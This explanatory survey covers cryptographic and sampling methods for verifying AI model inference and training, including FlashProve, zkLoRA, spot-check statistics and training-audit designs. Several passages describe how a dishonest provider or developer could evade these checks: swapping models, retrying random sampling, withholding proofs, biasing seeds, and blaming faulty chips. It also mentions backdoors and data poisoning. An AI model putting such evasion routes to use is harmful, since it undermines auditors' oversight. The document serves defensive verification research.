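Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees (completeness, soundness and zero knowledge) in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two verifiers. One is written in Lean, and the team proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. It is slow, so the team intends a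 faster C++ verifier for everyday use. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

Errors are still possible, because Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match, and a person has to check that the Lean statements express the intended properties. Nobody has formally verified the prover. This matters less for soundness, because a sound verifier rejects proofs of false statements whatever software produced them. But the prover's code also does the masking that hides the weights, and a mistake there could leak them without making any proof fail.

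Keeping the weights secret also limits how long a commitment can be used. Each proof opens a few random positions in an encoded copy of the weights. Sable does not hide the values at those positions, and Solberg calculates that a client could recover every weight from about 19,000 proofs, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the values, but only for about 16 million requests per commitment. The provider must then publish a new commitment, and anyone relying on an audit of the old one will want evidence that the weights are the same.

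A bigger limitation is that FlashProve checks little of an answer. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, but chat services often use sampling, which picks a token at random according to the probabilities. Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof by default confirms only one token, the greedy choice after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. The 110 tokens a second are therefore mostly tokens the model reads, not answer tokens that the proof confirms. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than greedy choice. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes for the shorter reply.

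Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops. The client supplies a random number that helps determine each sampling draw, so the provider can't keep resampling until it gets an answer it likes.

Song's more basic objection to both systems, in *FlashProve-Next* (2026), is that they prove the computation of a whole-number stand-in for the model that providers normally serve. On two sets of text, FlashProve's stand-in chose a different greedy token from the ordinary 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. An honest provider that served the 16-bit model and used FlashProve to check 300 single tokens from similar text could expect to fail 20 to 28 of the checks. To avoid this, it would have to change its product and serve customers the stand-in. That may be acceptable, since Solberg's stand-ins for two newer models came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general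 knowledge and school mathematics.

### Seventy times what?

According to Anthropic, proving takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The baseline is vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running Maverick on eight H100s with 8-bit numbers. The overhead per GPU was about 72 times across the runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. A busy server handles many requests at once, so it usually spends less GPU time on each, and the same proof takes a larger multiple of that time.

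Song quotes nearly the same range, 71 to 93, as a multiple of prefill time, the time a model takes to read its input. The baseline matters a lot because generating text takes much more GPU time per token than reading it. In Solberg's figures, proving a text of 4,096 tokens, the last 16 of them generated, took 92.5 seconds. That is 50 times as long as Solberg's own whole-number software took to do the same work, but about 90 times as long as a faster serving program took with 8-bit numbers. The faster program read the input in 0.46 seconds, so the proof took about 200 times as long as reading alone.

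The overhead for a service that mostly writes long answers could therefore be well below 72, if one pass over the finished text were enough to prove the whole answer. But FlashProve's 1,024-token limit rules out long conversations, and the computation needed to relate every token to every earlier one grows with the square of the length. Solberg's 4,096-token proof cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. That is a small expense for an auditor investigating one suspicious answer, but it would add up for a company proving each of the billions of answers it sells.

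### Proving a test score

A developer can also use proofs of inference to back up a published test result. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a method in which the developer runs the model on every test question and proves each answer, with the same hash of the weights in every proof. The developer then publishes the proofs together as an attestation that a model with that hash achieved that score.

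The simplest attestation is a bundle of all the proofs and answers. Anyone can use it to recompute the score or look for problems the developer didn't report, such as a face-recognition system working better on white men than on other people. But a competitor could train a copy of the model on the answers. The alternative is a further proof that verifies all the others and reveals only the score. This takes more computation to produce, and somebody has to audit the code that calculates the score.

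South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models, including image classifiers and a small GPT-2-style language model. In a test on handwritten digits, the full attestation was under 100 MB. The proofs hid the weights but revealed the general type of model.

FlashProve makes such attestations conceivable for much larger models. A 500-question multiple-choice test needs only one token per answer, which suits FlashProve's default setting. If each question fits within 1,024 tokens, the test takes 21 batches and about 78 minutes on one H100.

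The same hash then links the test to later use. Under a strategy that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove", the provider gives each answer at once and then, seconds or minutes later or longer, sends a proof that the tested weights produced it. Alternatively, the provider proves an answer only when a customer challenges it. Either arrangement would also deal with the problem that Ristea and Mavroudis found, since a commitment stays tied to one set of weights even if the weights behind a model's name change. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) thought that current methods could feasibly prove which version of a model is running. They also noted that developers have their own reason to want such proof, since it could reveal tampering by insiders.

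### Cheaper methods with weaker guarantees

Several researchers have tried to avoid proving the whole computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a record of the computation with a Merkle tree, then reveals only the parts along a few randomly chosen paths through the computation. This cut proving time for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights from minutes to milliseconds. However, the check can miss a small change to the computation if none of the sampled paths passes through the change.

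Song's FlashProve-Next also uses sampling, but is designed to work with the floating-point software that providers already use. The provider commits to its record of a run and then proves randomly selected blocks of it, allowing for normal rounding error in each. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, k samples catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. By default, the system's guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation in some category is bad, so a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass every time. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as routing a request to a smaller model, make far more than half of the computation bad. Lowering the threshold to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6. Song has not yet shown savings on a large model, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion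 weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes two protocols that use private computation to check the server's work. One of them, run with multiparty computation, was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method on a single pass through Llama 2, but it does not give the same guarantees. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) combines enclaves with occasional zero-knowledge proofs, and in simulations it ran at 99% of the speed of an ordinary central service.

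### Proving only some of the answers

A provider can also prove only some requests, without weakening the individual proofs. If proving a request takes 72 times the GPU time of serving it, proving every request adds 7,200% to the service's GPU time, while proving one in a thousand adds 7.2%. A service that handles a million 1,024-token requests a day would then have to prove 1,000 of them. At FlashProve's speed, that would take one H100 about two and a half hours.

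If a fraction f of the answers come from a swapped model and an auditor checks k answers at random, the chance of catching at least one swapped answer is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If f is 1%, 300 checks will catch the provider about 95% of the time. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many answers the provider gives, so a larger service can check a smaller share of its answers. A customer who makes 2,000 requests a month and checks one in 1,000 would make only two checks, and would catch a 1% swap about 2% of the time. Customers would have a better chance if they pooled their checks through one auditor.

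The formula assumes that checking a swapped answer always exposes it, which is not true of single-token checks. If the cheaper model would have chosen the same token 80% of the time, a check exposes only one swapped answer in five, and 300 checks catch the provider with a probability of about 45%. Even if checking always exposed a swap, it would take about 3,000 checks to reach 95% when f is 0.1%. Spot checks should therefore deter a company that swaps models to save money, because it has to swap many answers to save much. They offer little protection against someone who tampers with a few answers to one important user.

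Spot checks work only if the provider can't change its answers after learning which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it could run the advertised model only for those. To prevent this, the provider can put each day's requests and answers into a Merkle tree and publish the root before the auditor draws the sample. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the provider similarly commits to the numbers the model computes internally before a random function picks the positions that others will recompute.

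The provider must not control which answers are sampled either. If it chose the sample by hashing its own root, it could keep making trivial changes to the tree until the sample missed every swapped answer. When 300 checks have a 4.9% chance of missing them all, this would take about 20 attempts on average. This is the retrying problem of the Fiat–Shamir transform again, and it is one reason Song's system needs as many as 315 samples. The system uses 153 when outsiders supply the randomness after the provider commits, though with a less demanding security target.

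Customers also need to check that the answers they received are the ones under the root, because a dishonest provider could send them answers from a cheap model and put answers from the advertised one in the tree. If a dishonest answer is drawn for proof, the provider can always withhold the proof and blame a technical fault, so the rules have to specify in advance how many missing proofs count as a failure.

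## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A proof of inference shows that certain weights produced an answer, but showing where the weights came from requires a proof of training. With a proof of training, a hospital could check that a model was trained only on an approved set of records. By late 2026 researchers could prove the training of small image classifiers, and single fine-tuning steps for language models with up to 13 billion weights. Proving the full training of a leading language model would still cost far more than the training itself.

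### What the proof has to show

The developer publishes commitments to the training data D, the starting weights W₀, the final weights W_T and a random seed s. The seed is a number from which software generates all the random choices in a run, so the same seed always gives the same choices. The developer then proves that it knows values that open the four commitments and satisfy

W_T = Train(D, W₀, s),

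where Train is a public program. In its simplest form, Train repeats one step T times. Each step uses the seed to pick a batch B_t of examples from D and then computes

W_(t+1) = W_t − η × g(W_t, B_t).

Here g is the gradient, which measures how fast the error on the batch grows as each weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 3, and multiplies its input by w, so an input of 2 gives 6. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is (6 − 10)² = 16 and the gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises to 3.16 and the model's answer to 6.32. A proof of this training step has to cover the answer, the gradient and the update, and for a real model it has to do so across billions of weights.

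The proof keeps the data and weights secret, but not the training procedure. Balan and colleagues point out that the verification algorithm effectively contains this procedure, which is often a trade secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that zero-knowledge proofs do not hide a model's architecture either. A developer whose main advantage is its training procedure may therefore be reluctant to use these proofs.

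### Why training is harder to prove than inference

A proof of training must cover more computation than a proof of inference. Inference needs only a forward pass, from input to output, while training also works backwards through the layers to find the gradients, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

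Training also changes the weights at every step. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to a model with 400 billion weights. That hardly matters in inference, where one commitment can serve millions of requests, but if a prover needed 39 minutes after each of 100,000 training steps, the commitments alone would take more than seven years. The proof also has to show that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and that no step is left out.

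Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) warn in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a prover who can choose the random seed may be able to bias the model while running the algorithm correctly. A lender could train a thousand models with different seeds, keep the one that rejected the most applicants from some group, and supply a valid proof for it. An auditor could prevent this by choosing the seed after the lender had committed to the data, as long as the lender couldn't abandon a run it disliked and ask for another seed.

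### Linking the steps together

The first practical proofs of training covered logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) describes this system, which Sanjam Garg and colleagues published in 2023. On a 4 GB dataset, it had an overhead of about 4,000 times. The proof was hundreds of megabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the data.

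*zkDL* (2023) extended proofs of training to neural networks. It combines proofs for different layers and steps instead of following the order of training. It can do this because the developer already knows the weights at every step when proving starts, so different machines can work on different steps at once. Balan and colleagues report a proving time of under a second per update for a network with 10 million weights.

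If each step has its own proof, though, a longer run leaves more for the verifier to check. Kaizen, the system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) present in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, avoids this with recursion. Call the commitments to the successive weights c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on:

- The first proof shows that a correct training step leads from c₀ to c₁.
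- The second shows that a correct step leads from c₁ to c₂, and that the verifier's program accepts the first proof.
- The third shows that a correct step leads from c₂ to c₃, and that the verifier's program accepts the second proof.

Each proof in Kaizen covers a training step and also shows that the previous proof passes verification. Checking the latest proof therefore indirectly checks all the earlier ones, which can be thrown away. The verifier's program is short compared with a training step, so including it in each proof is practical. The proof stays the same size however long training continues, and the developer doesn't have to decide the number of steps in advance.

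### From small networks to fine-tuning

Each Kaizen step took about 15 minutes, so 10,000 steps would take about 102 days. The network had one forty-thousandth as many weights as Llama 4 Maverick. Researchers turned to fine-tuning to work with larger models. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model a little further for a particular purpose.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of weights, LoRA might add the product of a 4,096 × 8 grid and an 8 × 4,096 grid, which leaves 65,536 new numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update.

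The table compares zkLoRA with three systems for smaller models, using figures from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). One of the three, ZkAudit, also lets a developer answer questions about the training data.

| System | Model | Weights | Time to prove | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | 600 seconds, plus 3,690 for commitments | 350 MB |
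| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step, plus 218 for commitments | 1.63 MB |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step | 9 kB |
| zkLoRA | Six language models | 3 to 13 billion, nearly all left unchanged | 122 to 249 seconds per step, plus 156 to 554 for commitments | 136 to 233 MB for the commitments alone |

Each zkLoRA step trained on one example, whereas fine-tuning in practice usually uses larger batches. Liao and colleagues report that checking a proof takes under four seconds. But when Xia and colleagues ran the software on a 7-billion-weight model, checking took 12 to 40 seconds, depending on text length.

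*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines LoRA with recursion. It reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and a final certificate of 4 to 6 MB for the whole run. These figures are hard to compare with the others because Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported.

### What would it cost to prove a large training run?

In 2024, Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove one training step on a small network. If a GPU needs about two milliseconds to run such a step without a proof, proving it takes about 440,000 times as long. Baker and colleagues also considered the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs enormous as of early 2025. If proving a training run cost 500,000 times as much as the run itself, the proof for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion, nearly half of the world's annual economic output.

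Later results suggest a much lower figure. Xia and colleagues measured zkLoRA's proving time on the 7-billion-weight model at 5,000 to 11,000 times the duration of an ordinary fine-tuning step, and they put the overhead in zkLoRA's published results at about 1,000 times. Proving the same $100 million run would cost between $100 billion and $1.1 trillion at these overheads.

Even that figure is probably too low, because LoRA avoids much of the work of full training, in which the developer would have to prove a gradient for every weight and commit to all the weights again after each step. But proofs of inference have improved quickly, and if the overhead for training fell to FlashProve's 70 to 95 times, the proof would cost $7 billion to $9.5 billion. Using more machines would produce the proof sooner but not reduce its cost, so some proposals have the developer commit to every step and prove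 or repeat only a random sample.

### The rounding problem

All these systems also have to reconcile the exact arithmetic of proofs with the rounded arithmetic of GPUs. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 100 and 0.4 first gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

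As with inference, a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can change how the result is rounded. In training, these differences go into the weights and affect every later step, so two honest runs with the same data and seed can end with different weights. Arithmetic in a finite field has no rounding, and its sums are the same in any order. A proof that uses this arithmetic therefore has to describe every rounding and fix the order of every sum, and the developer has to train in exactly that way.

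Using whole numbers for training, as Sable does for inference, would be simpler, but training depends on very small changes to the weights. If the software stores each weight to the nearest 0.001 and every step calls for an increase of 0.0002, ordinary rounding cancels the increase each time. After 1,000 steps the weight should have risen by 0.2, but it hasn't moved. Storing more digits solves this but makes the proof slower. The software could instead round up at random, with a one-in-five chance at each step, so that the weight rises by the right amount on average, but then the proof also has to cover those random choices.

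Akgül and colleagues report that fine-tuning with proof-friendly arithmetic raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 2% to 3%. Xia and colleagues list among their open questions whether such arithmetic is accurate enough for training in general.

Another possibility is to let the proof tolerate rounding. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the prover and verifier both round their numbers. For a computation C, an input x and a claimed result y, the protocol uses two tolerances, Δ₀ and a larger Δ. The verifier always accepts an honest prover if y is within Δ₀ of the exact answer C(x), and almost always rejects if y is more than Δ away. If the distance is between Δ₀ and Δ, the verifier may accept or reject.

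Rounding is a problem for sum-check, which relies on two different polynomials agreeing at very few points. A verifier that allows for rounding has to accept near matches, and different polynomials can nearly match at many points. A cheating prover could therefore shrink its error a little in each round until it was small enough to pass. Earlier in 2026, Bitan and colleagues worked out how to control this shrinking within sum-check. Das and colleagues extended the method to computations with many layers by drawing the verifier's random numbers from a circle in the complex plane and calculating the tolerances backwards from the final check.

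So far this is a theorem without software or timings. The number of digits it requires also grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and every training step adds another forward and backward pass. A developer would therefore probably have to prove each step separately, with its own tolerance. The developer could then push the weights in the same chosen direction at every step while staying within the tolerance, so somebody would have to work out how far that could change a model.

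### Proving the result instead of the path

Some claims about training concern only the final model. Tan and colleagues prove that a model is close to the best possible one for its data, a property they call optimum vicinity, without proving the steps that led there. The size of the statement to prove does not depend on the number of training steps. The developer also gains little by choosing a convenient random seed, because an honest run with any seed should end near the same optimum.

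The method works only for convex problems, in which the error forms a single bowl. In many such problems, the slope at any point limits how far away the bottom can be. For example, if the error is (w − 5)², its slope is 2(w − 5), so a slope of 0.2 means that w is 5.1, which is 0.1 from the best value of 5. The error of some simple models, including logistic regression, has this shape. The error of a large neural network has many valleys, so a gentle slope doesn't show that the weights are near the best ones, or that they came from the claimed data.

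Liang and colleagues do cover language models. Their system is called zkLLMPoT, short for zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but it proves how well a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses, rather than how the model was trained. The auditor first says what it will measure, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the text only after that, so the developer can't train the model on it. The developer then runs the model on the text and proves the score, as in the proofs of test results in the previous section.

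Liang and colleagues estimate that a complete proof for 512 tokens of text takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They got these times by adding up the proving times from separate tests of each operation on made-up numbers. The smaller models' proofs are 17 to 20 MB, and checking one takes less than half a second.

The usual score is the loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct tokens. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which further training on biomedical text cut the loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, meaning the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 27% to 37%. A proof of such a drop would be good evidence that a developer had delivered the medical model it promised, but it would not rule out that the developer had trained the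 model on stolen patient records.

An auditor could also test whether a single document was in the training data, since an unusually low loss on it may mean that the model memorised it. But Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a particular record was included.

### Claims about the data

Questions about the training data may be easier to answer by querying the data directly. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit as having two stages. The developer first proves that it trained the model on a committed dataset. Auditors can then ask questions about that dataset, and the developer answers each with a proof. For example, a photographer could ask whether a certain picture is in the dataset without seeing any of the others. The query would have to check for similar pictures as well as exact copies, because otherwise the developer could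 hide the photograph by changing one pixel.

The second stage doesn't require the developer to prove the training again, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But without the first stage, the answers are about a dataset that may be unrelated to the model. If the first stage takes too much computation, a language-model developer can still prove things about a dataset, but auditors would need other evidence that the model was trained on it.

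A developer might also want to prove that it trained a model with differential privacy. The usual method limits how much any one record can change the weights in a single step and then adds random noise. The VeriDP system proves that both steps were carried out. Xia and colleagues report that it takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core, for models with up to 11.2 million weights. At the slower speed, one pass through 50,000 examples would take about five days.

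In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) try to connect a language model to its data without proving the training steps. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of an approved dataset. When the model answers a question, the developer supplies a proof that ties together the answer, the committed weights and the signed dataset. Producing the proof takes less than a second. Namazi and colleagues describe this as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its current state without exposure to the approved data. That is weaker than a proof of training, because it does not rule out that the model also learned from other data, such as stolen records.

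## Can checking a sample of a training run be enough?

Proving every step of a large training run would take far more computation than the run itself, so several groups have proposed proving or repeating only a few randomly chosen steps. Checking a sample would expose a developer who faked a large part of a run, but it would probably miss one who altered a single step.

During training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights, known as checkpoints, and commits to them. A verifier later picks some stretches between checkpoints at random. For each one, someone loads the checkpoint at the start, repeats the training steps on the committed data and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. GPU rounding can make the two differ slightly even if the developer is honest. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore divides the gap by the distance the weights moved during the stretch. If the weights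 moved 10 units and the repeat ends 0.1 units from the saved checkpoint, the error is 1%.

The developer must commit before anyone draws the sample, as with spot checks of a model's answers. *SciCheck* uses random numbers that don't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. In *OVIG* (2026), each stretch of training begins with the checkpoint that ended the previous one, so a developer can't assemble a record from pieces of unrelated runs.

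Whoever repeats the sampled training steps has to see the weights and the data. Much of the research on sampling has looked for ways to let an outsider rely on the result without repeating the steps themselves.

### Early attempts

The idea began as a way to settle ownership disputes. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, imagined that someone had stolen a company's model. The thief would have the final weights but not the checkpoints that led to them. The company could give its checkpoints to a trusted verifier, who would repeat some of the training steps. Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. But Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that the checks could be cheated, and that a provably secure version would require solving open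 problems in learning theory.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to laws and treaties. Chips would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and developers would store a full record of each training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the declared runs accounted for the snapshots. They could use these checks to enforce a limit on the total computation in a run.

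Shavit's plan needed a way to tell a true training record from a forged one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed several tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A developer could declare already-trained weights as the starting point of its run, so the paper requires the starting weights and the order of the data to follow from a random seed fixed in advance.

Another test works because a language model briefly does unusually well on text it has just trained on. The verifier measures how much the model improved between two checkpoints, both on the documents the developer claims to have used and on documents it didn't train on. The verifier then finds the level of improvement that 10% of the unseen documents fall below. Suppose that only 3% of the claimed documents fall below it. If the developer had skipped a share κ of the claimed documents, those would behave like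 the unseen ones, so at least κ × 10% of the claimed documents would fall below that level. So κ can be at most 30%.

This needs only a small sample of documents from each stretch, and Choi and colleagues say their checks can take as little as 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. But they don't claim that the checks are provably secure, and they expect any check that uses so little computation to miss changes to a few documents. The verifier also has to see the weights and the training data, which a developer might refuse to show to a regulator, let alone a rival government.

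### Proving the sampled steps in zero knowledge

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose that the developer repeat the sampled steps itself and prove in zero knowledge that the results match its commitments. Their design covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and assumes a dense model, in which every token passes through all the weights.

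Before training starts, the developer publishes a single hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of one training step. The specification lists every operation, how to round the result, the order in which to add numbers, and what the machines send one another. The program that checks the steps is public but takes the specification as a secret input, so the same program works for any model. An outsider could infer the number of layers and the model's rough size, but the rest of the architecture would stay hidden, unlike in earlier zero-knowledge systems.

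During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer at every step, and the developer publishes the resulting Merkle roots in a chain. The developer could still invent a consistent set of numbers for a run that never took place, so the auditor also installs network taps on the links between machines. A large model is spread over many machines that constantly exchange partial results, and the taps hash this traffic as it passes, creating an independent record that the developer's numbers must match.

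For example, suppose one machine receives the inputs 3 and 1, multiplies them by the weights 2 and −1, and sends the sum, 5, to a second machine. If the auditor challenges this operation, the developer proves that:

- the inputs 3 and 1 are under the Merkle root it published for that layer's inputs
- the weights 2 and −1 are under the root for the weights at that step
- 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5
- the 5 is under the root for the layer's outputs, and also in the message that the tap hashed.

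The auditor learns that all four statements are true without seeing the numbers. The GPUs do the heavy computation again outside the proof, and the proof covers only the checks.

The third check follows the GPU's own rounded arithmetic, whereas FlashProve and Sable prove a whole-number version of the model. Rounding can make Freivalds' quick test for matrix products reject a correct product, so the auditor instead checks random entries of each product. With 4,605 entries checked, the chance of missing a change that affects at least 1% of a product's entries is about 1 in 10^20. This sampling makes the proof of a step roughly 100,000 times smaller than if it covered every entry.

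The design has three types of proof:

- The genesis proof comes before the run. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one full training step on them as specified. This shows that the specification describes a computation the developer's machines can actually perform.
- Step proofs answer challenges during the run or after it. A challenge can cover a single operation, one layer or a whole step.
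- An ex-ante attestation enforces a limit that the developer commits to in advance, such as a maximum number of operations. Each step proof adds to a running total and checks that it is still within the limit.

### What the design would cost

Peigné and colleagues estimate the costs for a $100 million run that trains a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights:

| Item | Estimated cost | Share of the run's cost |
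|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs' arithmetic exactly repeatable | $1.6 million to $8.2 million | 1.6% to 8.2% |
| Hashing the intermediate numbers | $0.5 million to $1.5 million | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Storing the weights from the latest 100 steps (81 TB) | About $50,000 a year | Under 0.1% |
| Answering 10,610 challenges, most of them about single operations | About $326,000 | About 0.33% |
| Total | About $2 million to $10 million | About 2% to 10% |

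Proving one operation would cost about $12, but proving a full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. The mix of challenges in the table includes only ten full steps.

These are mostly design estimates. Peigné and colleagues measured the overhead of repeatable arithmetic, but only on a model with 7 billion weights, using eight GPUs. The overhead rose from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192, so it could be higher for models trained on longer texts. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about three years, compared with six to ten for special verification chips.

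That timetable depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of training in the GPU's own arithmetic, which nobody has done for a full language model. If this is impossible, the design will have to change. Someone also has to work out which bytes on the network correspond to which numbers in the model, because the standard communication software has no fixed public format.

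Faulty chips could also make these checks less reliable. Large data centres see roughly one undetected calculation error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 such errors. A check that hit one would fail even if the developer were honest, so a dishonest developer could blame deliberate changes on bad hardware.

Limited storage restricts when the auditor can ask questions. Each copy of the weights takes 810 GB, and the 81 TB in the table holds only the latest 100 steps. Keeping every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81,000 TB. The developer could instead keep occasional checkpoints and use repeatable arithmetic to recreate the steps between them. Or the auditor could draw a sample from each batch of 100 steps before the developer deletes it. In every case, a missing record has to count as a failure.

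The design also leaves out much of how companies now train their leading models:

- It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, in which the model itself decides during training which parts will process each token.
- It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a task and learns from how well they score.
- It assumes a single data centre, while some runs now span several.
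- The taps see traffic between machines but not traffic among the GPUs inside one machine.

Peigné and colleagues believe they can add all of these without starting again, but for now they remain on the list of open problems.

### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes working software that adds an entry to a signed record each time training updates the weights. The entry commits to the batch of data, and to the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. The optimiser state is the set of running averages that many training methods use to decide how far to move each weight. The software then repeats about 1% of the updates on the developer's own machines and adds the results to the record. A verifier only has to check the record, without repeating any training or learning the training method.

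Hashing billions of weights at every update would be slow, so the software first condenses them by multiplying each grid of weights by a fixed random grid with far fewer columns. It then hashes the smaller product. Changing a few weights in a row of the grid always changes the hash. A change that leaves the hash intact must alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch when the software repeats the update and compares a randomly chosen weight.

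Liu and Sharma trained models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, on two GPUs, the software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In other tests, they secretly swapped, added or removed training text. By repeating 1% of updates, the system caught almost every attempt that earlier research suggests is big enough to poison a model. It also caught added text, which the memory test from Choi and colleagues could not do reliably, since a model that remembers all the declared documents may still have trained on others.

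They also tried to alter a finished model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint exposed every attempt they reported. These results are encouraging, but the mathematical guarantee is weaker. If an attacker found a change that affected 10% of the weights but left both the fingerprint and the optimiser state intact, repeating that update would catch it only one time in ten.

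The record also lets someone who has a particular text, such as a test question, check whether it was in the training data. The software makes this possible by hashing every sequence of a set number of tokens. The check would miss a reworded version of the question.

The system's greatest weakness is that it runs entirely on the developer's machines. A hash of each entry determines whether the software repeats that update, so a developer who could compute the hashes freely could retry until the software skipped it. To prevent this, the hash includes a secret key that changes with every update. Liu and Sharma keep the key inside a program they have scrambled to make it hard to read or alter, and they assume that the developer can't break into it. They tested this by asking an AI model, Kimi K3, to forge a record. It failed after eight hours, but that is weak evidence that a company or government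 with months to try would also fail. They note that a zero-knowledge proof could replace the scrambled program, but it would be slower. For now, the system is better suited to its original purpose of helping researchers trust one another's published results.

### How much a sample can catch

The spot-check formula from the section on inference applies to training steps too. If a run has a million steps and a verifier checks 1,000 of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one faked step depends heavily on how many there are:

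| Faked steps | Chance of hitting at least one |
|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | Almost certain (the chance of a miss is below 1 in 10^45) |
| 10,000 (1%) | 99.996% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 63% |
| 100 (0.01%) | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

If a developer alters a single training step, checking later steps won't reveal it, because the developer computes them correctly from the altered weights. In a run of a million steps, the verifier would have to check 950,000 to have a 95% chance of including the altered one. A verifier that checked the right step could still miss the change if it examined only some of the numbers and the developer had altered very few.

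Small changes to the training data can greatly affect a model. Liu and Sharma cite Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of documents needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as models grow. In a longer run, the same documents appear in a smaller share of the steps, so a fixed number of checks is less likely to find them.

Sampling therefore suits rules about quantities. A verifier can use it to check the size of a model, the amount of data, or whether nearly all of the training followed the declared procedure. It would also work for a rule that at most 5% of the training documents may contain material that a public classifier flags as dangerous. A random sample of about 6,600 documents is enough to estimate the flagged share to within two percentage points with 99% confidence, however large the dataset is.

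But sampling is a poor way to enforce a rule when even one violation matters, such as a ban on training on a stolen file or on inserting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. Under such rules, the developer would have to prove every training step. Peigné and colleagues list this as a possible later version of their design, which would use recursion as Kaizen does.

### Proving how much computation a run used

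The most promising use of sampling is to enforce limits on training computation. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. According to Peigné and colleagues, enforcement relies on developers' own reports. They put the training of Llama 3.1's largest version at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the Act's threshold.

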